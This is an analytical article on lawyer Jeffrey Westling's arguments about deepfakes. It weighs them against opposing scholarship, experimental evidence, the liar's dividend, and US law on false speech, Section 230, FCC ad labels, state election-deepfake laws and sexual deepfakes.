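# Jeffrey Westling on deepfakes and AI legislation

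## Westling's career and the legal background

Jeffrey Westling is an American lawyer who works on technology policy. Since January 2019, Westling has written about deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Westling repeatedly argues that public alarm tends to exaggerate the danger and that lawmakers should not rush to write special rules for deepfakes. This argument bears on two US legal disputes, over how far states may go in restricting deepfakes and whether Congress should stop states from writing their own AI laws.

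Westling left the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, in autumn 2025 and is now a senior scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that applies economics to legal questions. Some websites still list Westling's old position as the Forum's director of technology and innovation policy.

### Career

Westling has worked mostly in telecommunications, with deepfakes as a sideline. After a bachelor's degree in ecology and evolutionary biology at the University of Arizona, Westling earned a law degree at the University of Colorado. ICLE's biography page, *Jeffrey Westling*, lists a research job from those years at Silicon Flatirons, the university's technology-policy center. It also lists internships with two federal agencies, the law firm Hogan Lovells and AT&T's federal regulatory office. Westling drew on biology in a February 2019 essay on deepfakes,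 which attributes people's readiness to believe their friends to how trust evolved in human groups.

Westling joined the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, on 13 November 2017, according to ProPublica's *Jeffrey R. Westling*, an entry in a database of government staff. Westling was a legal fellow to Commissioner Brendan Carr, who became the agency's chairman in 2025. The R Street Institute's *About Jeffrey* lists wireless infrastructure and the legal classification of broadband as areas of work in that job. In 2024, after leaving the FCC, Westling filed a comment with the agency on AI in political advertising.

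Westling next worked at the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank. Westling was there by 30 January 2019, the date of the first article on *jeffrey.westling's Techdirt Profile*, which collects Westling's pieces for the technology news site Techdirt. That article's byline gives the title "policy associate". Westling was a fellow by June, according to a statement for the House hearing *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes* (Westling, 2019), and a resident fellow by October 2020. Westling moved to the American Action Forum sometime between then and September 2024, when Westling signed the FCC filing as the Forum's director of technology and innovation policy.

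The departure is easier to date. The American Action Forum's *Technology and Innovation Policy Internship*, a notice online on 11 October 2025, still had interns reporting to Westling. On 23 October, the Forum advertised the director's job. On 5 November, ICLE (2025) announced in *ICLE Welcomes Four New Scholars* that Westling had joined and would work on broadband deployment and spectrum management. The Forum advertised the vacancy again in January 2026, and its notice for fall 2026 interns names Nick Krosse as director. The Forum's *Jeffrey Westling* page now lists him as "former". Some other pages still give his old title, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) speaker profile *Jeffrey Westling*, whose latest listed event is a panel from October 2024.

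### R Street and the American Action Forum

R Street says its purpose is to support "free markets and limited, effective government". It belongs to the free-market part of the center-right and raises money from donors.

The Forum is a non-profit that wants "a smaller, smarter government", according to the job notice *Director of Technology & Innovation Policy* (2025). It was looking for a director committed to free-market solutions and interested in "sensible conservative policy solutions". That puts the Forum on the center-right, like R Street, but somewhat closer to conventional conservatism.

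So both employers consistently preferred fewer rules, and Westling's work from those years probably leans the same way. That is a reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't determine whether the arguments are right.

### Deepfakes and the law on false speech

A deepfake typically shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. At a U.S. Senate hearing later that year, Senator Richard Blumenthal stressed that a street magician with no particular technical skill had made the fake.

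The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who made fake pornographic videos of celebrities, as Westling recounted in January 2019. A sexual fake can injure the person it depicts even when every viewer knows that it is fake, whereas the Biden call did damage only if listeners believed it. Much of Westling's early argument is about whether viewers will be fooled, so it applies far more directly to fakes like the Biden call than to sexual ones.

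The First Amendment has no general exception for lies. When a law singles out speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning a goal of the highest importance, and that it is narrowly tailored, meaning roughly that no less restrictive measure would achieve that goal.

The leading case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005. The Supreme Court struck down the statute by six votes to three. Four of the six justices applied "exacting scrutiny", which in practice worked much like strict scrutiny. They accepted that the government had a serious interest in the integrity of military honors,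 but said it had not shown that such lies devalued the medal. They also thought that public ridicule or an online database of recipients could answer the lies without a prosecution.

The other two justices in the majority reached the same result under a milder test, which weighs the law's harm to speech against its benefit. So *Alvarez* does not quite establish that strict scrutiny applies to every law against lying. None of the six ruled out laws against fraud, defamation and perjury, where the lie does some specific legal harm. Congress responded in 2013 with a narrower statute, which covers people who lie about medals to get money or some other tangible benefit.

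A state ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates is open to challenge under this case law because it restricts political speech based on its content. *Destined to Deceive*, a *Michigan Law Review* note, discusses doubts about whether existing deepfake laws are constitutional and proposes regulating deepfakes by a standard of foreseeable harm. That standard would bring such laws closer to those against fraud and defamation, which *Alvarez* left intact. The factual dispute over deepfakes therefore has legal consequences. A state will find it harder to justify a special law against deepfakes if Westling is right that they deceive voters little better than cruder tricks do, and easier if they turn out to do distinctive damage.

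### Section 230 and preemption

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. If someone uploads a defamatory deepfake of a neighbor to a video site, the neighbor can sue the uploader, but Section 230 will usually block a suit against the site. Exceptions include federal crimes and claims under intellectual property law.

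Westling described the purpose of Section 230 in an April 2020 Techdirt article on the EARN IT Act, a bill on child sexual abuse material. Before 1996, by Westling's account, a platform was liable only for unlawful content it knew about. A small company that could not afford lawsuits therefore had a reason not to look, and the safest policy was not to moderate at all. Lawyers call this the moderator's dilemma. Section 230 removed it by letting platforms moderate without becoming liable for what they missed. Westling worried that the bill would create a vaguer standard of liability, which would instead push companies to delete lawful posts to be safe.

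Some members of Congress now want to make platforms' Section 230 immunity conditional. The Deepfake Liability Act, a bill from December 2025, would require platforms to meet a "duty of care" to keep it, Deseret News (2025) reported. Platforms would have to take basic steps against abusive deepfakes, investigate credible complaints, and remove intimate or privacy-violating material that victims identify. The bill would also clarify that AI-generated content does not automatically get Section 230 protection. This matters because the statute covers content from other people, and it isn't obvious who that other person is when a company's own model produces the image.

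Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Section 230 has this effect. For example, a California law requires platforms to review complaints about deceptive election content. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argues that Section 230 preempts this law and that the law also violates the First Amendment. Congress could resolve the preemption objection by passing a new law, but it could not resolve the First Amendment objection that way.

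For AI the larger question is whether Congress should preempt state rules across the board. It has declined so far. In 2025 a proposed moratorium on state AI laws came out of a budget bill by a vote of 99 to 1, and a later attempt to put preemption into a defense bill also failed, as CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* recounts. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

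Federal agencies can also preempt state law if Congress has given them the power. The FCC has asked whether it should eventually look at state limits on AI as part of a wider inquiry into rules that slow the building of wired networks. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

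The federal government can also pressure states without preempting their laws, by attaching conditions to funding. A state can then keep its law, but it loses the money. But in 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress had gone too far when it threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding unless the state expanded the program, because that left the state no real choice.

### Light-touch regulation

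People who favor light-touch regulation want government to use existing laws before writing new ones. The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan*, a 2025 article by the Forum's analyst Angela Luna on the Trump administration's AI strategy, states this position well. On this view, regulators keep early barriers low so that companies can experiment, and add "targeted safeguards" only where the risks are clear. In the meantime, general laws against fraud, deceptive practices and discrimination still apply to people who use AI. A scammer who clones a voice to trick someone out of money has committed fraud, even if no statute mentions deepfakes.

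Luna gives two main reasons. One is that technology moves faster than legislation, so detailed rules soon go out of date. This seems right, but it supports rules that don't name a particular technology, and such rules can be strict or lenient. The other reason is cost. Luna cites a study in which compliance could make up 17 percent of the cost of building an AI system, and warns that fifty different state regimes would hit small firms hardest. But the figure covers compliance with laws and standards of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the burden comes from differences between states.

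Luna also reports the critics' argument that states can act as "laboratories of democracy", testing rules that others may copy, and that preempting them before Congress has its own framework could leave consumers exposed. Much of the disagreement is about whether to wait for a harm to appear before legislating against it, as supporters of the light touch prefer. Critics think that for some harms this is too late.

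### Which texts are Westling's

Luna wrote the light-touch article, according to a press release from the American Action Forum. It is easy to mistake for Westling's because it appeared in 2025, when Westling still ran the Forum's technology program, and copies circulate without a byline. The Forum's *Angela Luna* page gives AI policy as Luna's field, whereas its page on Westling lists telecommunications, online content policy and antitrust. Westling may well have overseen the article, since the Forum's notice for the director's job makes the holder responsible for all of its technology policy products, but that would not mean Westling held every view in it.

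The same caution applies to the American Action Forum's *Compendium of AAF Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, which lists articles on AI policy without their authors. An unsigned Forum article can be attributed to Westling only if a byline is found. Westling's views also can't be attributed to the Forum, since a footnote in *Comments of Jeffrey Westling* (2024), the FCC filing, states that they are Westling's own and that the Forum "takes no formal positions as an organization".

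These are the main signed texts on deepfakes and related questions. All but the last predate the image generators of 2022, which let anyone make convincing synthetic pictures.

- 30 January 2019: "Deep Fakes: Let's Not Go Off the Deep End", a Techdirt essay that compares deepfakes with Photoshop.
- 28 February 2019: "Deception & Trust", a Techdirt essay on why people believe and share false content.
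- 13 June 2019: a written statement to the House Intelligence Committee on deepfakes and national security.
- 24 July 2019: "Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?", a paper for the communications-policy conference TPRC on how society would probably react.
- 8 January 2020: Westling (2020), a letter to a House consumer-protection subcommittee on manipulation and deception online.
- 9 April 2020: "The EARN IT Act Creates A New Moderator's Dilemma", the Techdirt article on Section 230.
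- 29 April 2020: "Game Of (Internet) Life", a Techdirt essay on how Twitter users handled an unconfirmed report of a mathematician's death.
- 17 September 2024: the FCC filing on whether political advertisements should disclose their use of AI.

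## 2019 to 2020: the argument that society would adapt to deepfakes

In September 2019, Westling presented *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* at the TPRC conference in reply to people who feared the "death of trust" in media. Westling thought they were assuming that good, cheap deepfakes could only lead viewers either to believe them without question or to stop believing video at all. He expected an outcome in between, in which people would develop "proxy mechanisms", indirect ways to judge whether a video is reliable, such as looking at who published it.

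Westling had already worked out much of the argument in two Techdirt essays from early 2019, *Deep Fakes* and *Deception & Trust*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Deceptive media is old. Westling's examples include Hannibal's fake war camp and Stalin's removal of enemies from photographs. (One example is wrong. Westling has the humorist Will Rogers imitating President Truman, but Rogers died ten years before Truman took office.)
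2. Realism is only part of what makes people believe something. They also go by who shared it, the context, and whether it fits what they already think.
3. People learn. Clumsy fakes and public scandals make them aware of the technology, and publishers, platforms and fact-checkers develop countermeasures.
4. The harm therefore shrinks over time, which weakens the case for new laws.

If people mostly believe what suits them, teaching them that video can be faked won't help much. Westling partly saw this problem, writing in the June 2019 statement to the House Intelligence Committee that education can reduce the effect of a well-made deepfake "to the extent that people desire the truth".

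### The Photoshop precedent

Westling's main historical case is Photoshop, which Adobe released in 1990 for anyone with a Macintosh. That year Newsweek published an article called "When Photographs Lie". China's leaders had tried to stop photographers from exposing their lies about the 1989 Beijing massacre, and Newsweek predicted that in future such governments wouldn't need to worry about photographers. The fear slightly predated Photoshop. Reason's *Before People Fretted About Fake Videos, People Fretted About Fake Photographs* describes a 1985 magazine story about digital retouching, with the headline "The End of Photography as Evidence of Anything".

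The public learned about photo editing largely through scandals. In June 1994, Time darkened O.J. Simpson's mugshot for its cover while Newsweek ran the unedited picture, so shoppers could see the two side by side. Fashion magazines retouched their cover models, and health organizations began to warn that these images contributed to eating disorders. Obvious editing mistakes, like an extra hand, became jokes. To win back trust, many news organizations adopted codes of ethics for photographs, and in 2003 the Los Angeles Times fired a war photographer who had merged two pictures from Iraq into one.

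By Westling's account, people stopped treating a photograph as proof and paid more attention to where it came from. Some still fell for fakes, but the predicted crisis never came and no major legislation was needed. R Street Institute's *How to counter deepfakery in the eye of the digital deceiver* (2020) quotes Westling on the general point: "Society has never relied solely on the content itself as a source of truth." Westling used the precedent again in the 2024 FCC filing.

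Photography does seem to have survived Photoshop as a source of news. An older episode also supports Westling's view that trust in pictures depends more on social norms than on the medium. According to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, newspapers routinely altered pictures in the 1880s and 1890s, and an editor remarked in 1898 that "everybody fakes". Yet photographs later came to count as strong evidence.

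But Westling offers no measure of how much trust fell or how much damage the fakes did. Westling quotes Fred Ritchin, a former picture editor of The New York Times Magazine, who thinks that trust in photographs has eroded for decades, and replies only that the crisis did not arrive. In most of the examples, moreover, people learned about the technique because it had already misled or hurt someone. Nor does learning always remove the harm. A teenager may know that a magazine has retouched a model and still feel worse for looking at the picture. (Sexual deepfakes raise a similar difficulty.)

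The Photoshop example also depends on editors' power to fire a photographer, which they don't have over anonymous accounts. Westling acknowledged that anyone with a smartphone could now make a fake, that the internet would spread it much faster, and that journalists' checks might work less well as fewer people relied on traditional news.

### The experiment on who shared an article

Westling based his claim that people judge by source partly on the Media Insight Project's *'Who Shared It?'* (2017), an experiment by the American Press Institute and the Associated Press-NORC Center. Researchers surveyed 1,489 American adults in November and December 2016. They first asked participants which of eight public figures, including Oprah Winfrey, Dr. Oz and the Surgeon General, they trusted on health. Each participant then saw a mock Facebook post from one of these figures, whom they either trusted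 or didn't.

The post led to an article about the risk of diabetes. Everyone read the same text, but half saw it attributed to the Associated Press (AP) and half to DailyNewsReview.com, a site the researchers had invented. The first two columns below give the share of people who thought the description fitted the article "very" or "extremely" well.

| Sharer and outlet | Got the facts right | Well reported and trustworthy | Would share the article |
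|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sharer, AP | 52% | 51% | 38% |
| Trusted sharer, invented site | 49% | 52% | 39% |
| Distrusted sharer, AP | 32% | 29% | 23% |
| Distrusted sharer, invented site | 37% | 40% | 26% |

So the sharer mattered a lot and the outlet hardly mattered. About half of the participants could remember who had shared the article, but only 19 percent could name the outlet. People seem unaware of this. In an earlier survey by the Media Insight Project, 66 percent of people who got news on Facebook said trust in the original source had a large effect on whether they believed a story, while 48 percent said the same about trust in the person who posted it.

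This is good evidence that a familiar sharer can make people believe a written article. It can't show that the sharer matters more than realism, because the researchers never varied realism. To test that, they would have had to show people convincing and unconvincing fake videos from both trusted and distrusted sharers. The article was also genuine and not about politics. The sharers were celebrities and officials, but Westling applied the result to people's own social networks. CBS News pointed out at the time that the study did not measure the effect of ordinary Facebook friends.

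The result also weakens the Photoshop precedent. Newspapers responded to photo editing by protecting their reputations, which only works if readers notice which newspaper they are reading. Here, readers trusted an invented website about as much as one of the world's largest news agencies. If people judge a video by who shared it, they may believe a deepfake because it came from a well-meaning friend.

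Westling's other evidence has a similar gap. The House statement cites research in which subjects read a description of a childhood event that never happened, and almost 30 percent came to "remember" it fully or in part. This shows that text can be enough to deceive people, but not whether a realistic video would deceive more of them.

### What Westling asked of Congress

Westling drew practical conclusions from this argument in three short documents. The first was a March 2019 R Street Institute policy sheet, written with Charles Duan, then the institute's director of technology and innovation policy. Westling and Duan said that any response should be narrowly tailored to specific harms and should target the person who makes and shares a harmful deepfake, rather than the technology. They also opposed changing Section 230 to make platforms liable, largely because platforms would remove too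 much content, a concern Westling later raised in the EARN IT article. They added that platforms already faced pressure from users and were investing in detection.

Three months later, in the House Intelligence statement, Westling asked Congress to concentrate on public education. His model was a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to warn about fake news, until viewers learn that the voice is the comedian Jordan Peele's. Westling conceded that "harm can and will occur while society adapts", so the aim was to shorten that period.

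In the January 2020 letter to the House, which enclosed the TPRC paper, Westling still expected society to adapt "independently" but wrote that Congress "may indeed have a role to play" in limiting the harm. Westling argued that any law should address the actual harms of deepfakes and avoid "overbearing regulations on the market". Westling also worried that a focus on new technology would distract from cruder fakes that exploit the same psychology.

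This position leaves room for some laws, such as one against using a cloned voice to commit fraud, even though the essays describe a society that adapts "on its own." But Westling didn't say which harms would justify a new law, or how much harm Congress should tolerate while people learn, so it is hard to say when the approach would have failed.

### Chesney and Citron's opposing case

The main opposing work is *Deep Fakes* (2019), a law review article by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Like Westling, they oppose a general ban, which they think would be unwise and probably unconstitutional, and they stress that people believe what fits their existing views. Westling infers that the technology matters less than people think, while Chesney and Citron infer that it is arriving in a society unusually ready to be fooled. They cite a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter, in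 which falsehoods were 70 percent more likely than accurate news to be retweeted.

Both sides discuss a 2018 fake in which Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appeared to tear up the US Constitution. The original image showed González tearing up a shooting target. Westling found the episode encouraging because the fake had about 5,000 likes and shares before it was debunked, while one tweet exposing it got more than 350,000. Chesney and Citron think luck played a large part, because the original image was easy to find, the national press was already watching, and the fakes were poorly made. Even then, many people believed them.

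Chesney and Citron seem to have the stronger argument. Likes and shares don't measure belief, and the people who shared the correction may not have been the people who had seen the fake. A candidate for county office can't count on reporters from national newspapers. Even when the original is easy to find, people may still believe the fake. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told Adams, a Tribune-Review journalist, that this happened with a 2019 video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that someone had slowed down to make her seem drunk. Westling had treated the same video as a useful lesson, because the news coverage taught millions of people that video can mislead.

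Timing is a further problem. Chesney and Citron describe "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which people make a decision they can't take back, such as an election. If a fake appears the night before the vote, it doesn't help the candidate if reporters expose it two days later or society adapts to deepfakes within five years. Westling mentioned a fake bribery video just before an election but gave no specific answer to it.

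Chesney and Citron would let platforms keep their Section 230 protection only if they took "reasonable steps" to stop illegal uses of their services. They accept Westling's objection that this could lead platforms to remove too much. To limit that risk, they suggest caps on damages, an expiry date for the law, and a rule that victims must notify the platform before suing. They and Westling disagree largely about whether such safeguards would work well enough.

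### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron's most direct challenge to Westling is that once people know convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim that a real recording is fake. They call this the "liar's dividend" and argue that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". If they are right, Westling's main remedy makes this problem worse.

In the January 2019 essay, Westling acknowledges the danger that anyone might gain "plausible deniability" for what they do on film. The idea of proxy mechanisms offers a possible reply, since people who have learned to check sources and context can also check a denial. For example, if three broadcasters filmed the same speech, the speaker would struggle to dismiss the footage as a deepfake.

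The liar gains a lot if people learn only that video can be fake, but little if they learn to check where a video came from. The first lesson is easier to teach. Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that general warnings about misleading articles made people less likely to believe true headlines as well as false ones. Westling's April 2020 essay on the death of the mathematician John Conway describes a small example. Twitter users noticed that the first report, which was true, had no source, and some suspected a hoax and deleted their condolences. They were being careful in just the way Westling recommends.

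False denials are common. In January 2021, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a real video of him conceding the election was a deepfake. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at a Detroit airport. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* lists Myanmar, Gabon, India and Spain among the countries where governments or politicians have disputed damaging recordings.

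Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work in *The Liar's Dividend*, which the American Political Science Review published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about a politician's scandal and then, in some cases, read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but had little or no effect when they had seen it on video. The video result gives Westling's argument some support. However, the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when most people had seen few convincing deepfakes, so denials may have become more effective against video since then.

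Attempts to exploit the liar's dividend, by dismissing real evidence as fake, have also failed in court so far, Tech Policy Press reports. Unlike someone scrolling through a phone, a court can rely on having time, rules of evidence and an opposing party with a reason to investigate. Some scholars still want more protection. Rebecca Delfino has proposed a separate stage at which the judge would first rule on whether evidence is authentic, according to *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (2026).

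### Evidence from elections and experiments

The 2024 elections went better than many people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases that WIRED magazine had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some campaigns, for instance, had used AI to translate speeches. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections that year. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and the percentage doesn't show how many people saw each item. Still, both findings fit the argument in Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019) that successful deception has never required advanced technology.

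The case that best fits Chesney and Citron's fears came slightly earlier, in Slovakia. Two days before the September 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio recording appeared in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The timing was as bad as Chesney and Citron had predicted, because Slovak law restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours, which made it harder to respond. Šimečka's party lost, but the effect of the recording is unknown. *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (de Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues that the recording can't be assumed to have decided the result, since Slovak voters already distrusted institutions, and politicians had been spreading similar stories.

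Experiments can isolate the effect of video better than elections can. The closest test of Westling's claim about realism is *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025), a study of 5,750 Americans. It presented invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as deepfake video, audio or text. Up to half of the participants found the deepfake videos credible, but the audio and text versions were about as credible. In a second task, participants had to tell real clips from fake ones, and their party loyalty mainly affected how they judged the real ones.

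This supports Westling's view that deepfakes are not a uniquely persuasive kind of lie. It does not support the idea that they are harmless, since a lie that convinces up to half its audience is a serious problem in any format. The mistakes about real clips are what you would expect if the liar's dividend works best on a politician's own supporters.

Westling also expected visible flaws to alert viewers, but that expectation has not held up well. In *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people identified deepfakes correctly about 55 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The fakes in those papers are older than today's generators. People who can't see the flaws have to rely on source and context, so Westling's argument now depends almost entirely on his proxy mechanisms.

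Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) provide some direct evidence on education in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, using the BuzzFeed video that Westling had recommended to Congress. They showed 2,005 people in Britain either the full video or a shortened version that left out the moment when Peele appears. Only about 16 percent of all participants were deceived. After the shortened versions, 35 to 37 percent were unsure whether Obama had said the words, compared with about 28 percent after the full video. Those who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media. Explaining the trick therefore helped with that fake, at least right after people watched it.

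Westling's central prediction is that deepfakes will do less harm as the public gets used to them. Testing this would require repeating the same measurements over several years, which none of these studies does. The 2024 elections could have been quiet because voters had adapted, because campaigns found cruder methods sufficient, or because few voters were open to persuasion.

A more recent study suggests that awareness has limits even when people are warned about a specific video. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and explicitly warned some of them beforehand that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence but did not remove it, and many of those who believed the warning still relied on the confession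 when judging whether the person was guilty.

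## 2024 to 2026: laws on deepfakes in elections, intimate images and likenesses

### The proposed label on political ads

In July 2024, the FCC proposed a rule that would require radio and television stations to ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated material and, if so, to disclose it both on air and in writing. The Conference Board, a business research group, pointed out that the FCC has no jurisdiction over streaming video or digital platforms. The same ad could therefore run online without a label.

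In a filing of 17 September 2024, Westling objected that AI was not the main problem and that labeling only some media could do harm, but did not ask the FCC to drop the rule. Westling wrote that labels "could provide benefits to Americans" and that a general transparency rule "raises few concerns in isolation".

Westling argued that campaigns can deceive people without AI, repeating the 2019 point about trust and existing beliefs. Someone who trusts Fox News or MSNBC may accept a pundit's unsupported claim there as readily as a realistic fake. Using AI can also backfire. In August 2024, Donald Trump reposted an AI-generated image in which Taylor Swift seemed to ask fans to vote for him, and coverage focused on the fact that a candidate was sharing fakes. Westling thought a picture of actors posing as Swift fans would have drawn far less coverage. This suggests that labeling AI content would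 leave most political deception untouched, though labels could still be useful.

Westling's more original argument was that labels on some ads could lead people to trust ads without them. Suppose a voter sees several television ads with a notice that they contain AI-generated content, and learns what the notice means. Later, on YouTube, she sees a deepfake ad in which a Senate candidate appears to insult veterans. It carries no notice because the FCC can't require one there. She may take the missing notice as a sign that the footage is real, which she would have had no reason to do without the television labels. By May 2024 both presidential campaigns had spent more on digital ads than on television, according to the filing, so the situation would have been common.

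This is plausible, but Westling cited no experiment on labels. It is also hard to reconcile with the first argument, because if belief depends mostly on trust and existing opinions, a missing label shouldn't persuade many people either.

The third argument was that stations could lose advertising to online rivals, which would not have to collect and store advertisers' answers. Campaigns might find labeled ads less valuable, or pay more for traditional editing to avoid the label. If stations also raised their prices to cover the paperwork, more advertising would move online. Westling gave no figures for these effects. NAB (2024), the broadcasters' trade association, added that the notices would use up airtime that advertisers had paid for.

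Westling asked the FCC to act only with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign finance, and only "if it has the authority". Westling also wanted a clear definition of the content covered and no significant penalties for stations that did not know an ad contained AI-generated content. EPIC, a privacy group, supported the rule because convincing fakes could damage trust in broadcasters as well as in elections. FIRE argued that the FCC had no statutory power to impose it.

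Later in September, the FEC acted separately from the FCC, voting 5–1 for an interpretive rule confirming that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies to AI. The FEC described the ban as "technology neutral", according to the AAPC, a trade association for political consultants. The ban covers, for example, a campaign that fraudulently claims to speak for its opponent, but it doesn't require labels. The advocacy group Public Citizen had wanted the FEC to go further. Its 2023 petition asked the agency to apply the ban to deliberately false AI content that lacked a clear disclosure, according to FEC commissioner Sean Cooksey. The FCC seems never to have adopted its label. In 2026, The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* still described the label only as something the agency "has considered".

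The FEC's decision fits the light-touch approach because it relies on existing law. It did not give Westling the coordinated labels requested in the filing.

### State laws on election deepfakes

States have done much more. By May 2026, 29 of them had laws on deepfakes in political messaging, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts Warn of Political Campaigns Made Fake by AI* (2026). Most of these laws require a disclosure or ban deepfakes shortly before an election. R Street's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* suggests that most states prefer disclosure partly because a ban is more likely to violate the First Amendment.

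Westling does not appear to have published a signed objection to any particular state election-deepfake law. The closest is the June 2019 House statement, in which Westling warned that overbroad laws on manipulated images and disinformation could hurt legitimate speech by "punishing borderline content" or by leading platforms to delete too much for fear of liability. California later passed AB 2839, aimed at people who distribute election deepfakes, and AB 2655, aimed at platforms. Federal judge John Mendez blocked both in August 2025, for different reasons.

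AB 2839 restricted "materially deceptive" election content and let anyone who received it sue for damages. The plaintiffs challenging the law included political humorists who use AI. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez ruled that it violated the First Amendment. As AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains, the court applied strict scrutiny. California had pointed to the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, and Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections. The law failed because it was not the least restrictive way to protect that interest.

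This is close to Westling's worry about borderline speech. AB 2839 exempted parody only if it carried a prominent disclaimer, for example, and a joke may not work if it has to be labeled as one. (The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the defeat of the California law, and of a similar one in Hawaii, to missing exemptions for satire, but California's law did have an exemption, with that condition.) The ruling doesn't support Westling's other claim, that deepfakes are no more dangerous than older lies. The court took the danger seriously but ruled against California because the law restricted too much speech.

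According to Reason Foundation's *Free speech rights secure a legal victory over California's restrictive deepfake laws*, AB 2655 would have required platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated political content near elections. X Corp. and the video site Rumble sued. Mendez held that Section 230 preempts the law and permanently barred California from enforcing it against the two companies. The judgment, quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, expressly leaves their free-speech claims undecided, so the case does not establish that the First Amendment forbids states to make platforms label deepfakes. The court also did not decide whether the law would have caused platforms to delete lawful posts, as Westling feared. The dispute was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, in March 2026, when the Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows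 to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026) announced a brief against the law.

If courts strike down deepfake laws, states have to rely on older ones, and Westling's approach assumes that these cover most of the real harm. Goldberg (2025) disagrees in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, which compares the risks that older election laws address with those behind the new deepfake laws. The older laws mostly concern voter suppression or intimidation, civil rights and fraudulent fundraising. Some states also forbid candidates to misrepresent themselves in certain ways, but those laws overlap only partly with the new ones. Goldberg concludes that deepfakes pose a different kind of risk and that states need new laws for them.

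The gap looks real. For example, someone could fake a recording in which a candidate for sheriff admits to taking bribes. It would contain no request for money or instruction not to vote. The candidate might sue for defamation, but the case would probably end long after the election. The FEC's interpretive rule wouldn't apply, because a sheriff's race isn't federal.

The Constitution limits how a state may close the gap. In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau (2026) reviewed the laws of 20 states and found that *Alvarez* strongly protects false political speech. Some of the gaps in older law probably exist because legislators could not constitutionally fill them. An actor who imitated the sheriff's candidate well could exploit the same gap, so Goldberg's finding also doesn't show that the problem is specific to the technology. A law against knowingly faking a candidate's words,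 by whatever means, would answer Goldberg's concern and avoid Westling's objection to singling out a technology, but it would still have to survive strict scrutiny.

### Sexual deepfakes and harm without deception

About 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic, according to a 2019 count cited in Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography*, and nearly all showed women who had not consented. Westling's 2019 argument for adaptation mainly concerned political deception, which accounted for a small minority of the deepfakes then in circulation.

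In January 2019, Westling tried to extend the argument to pornography. Westling called celebrity fakes an invasion of privacy and the outrage over them justified. Reddit had banned the community that made them. Westling wrote that the outcry would make the public more aware of the technology, "potentially stemming harms".

Awareness of deepfakes can reduce some of the harm. An employer who finds a sexual video of a job applicant may now suspect that it is fake, and a person whose real pictures have leaked may be able to deny them. But the main injury doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) cites research by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, in which victims describe feeling objectified and losing control over how their bodies are portrayed. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the law professor Jess Miers recounts how classmates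 of two high school students used "nudify" tools in October 2023 to turn photos from the students' social media profiles into explicit images. The classmates knew that the images were fake, so teaching them about deepfakes would not have helped.

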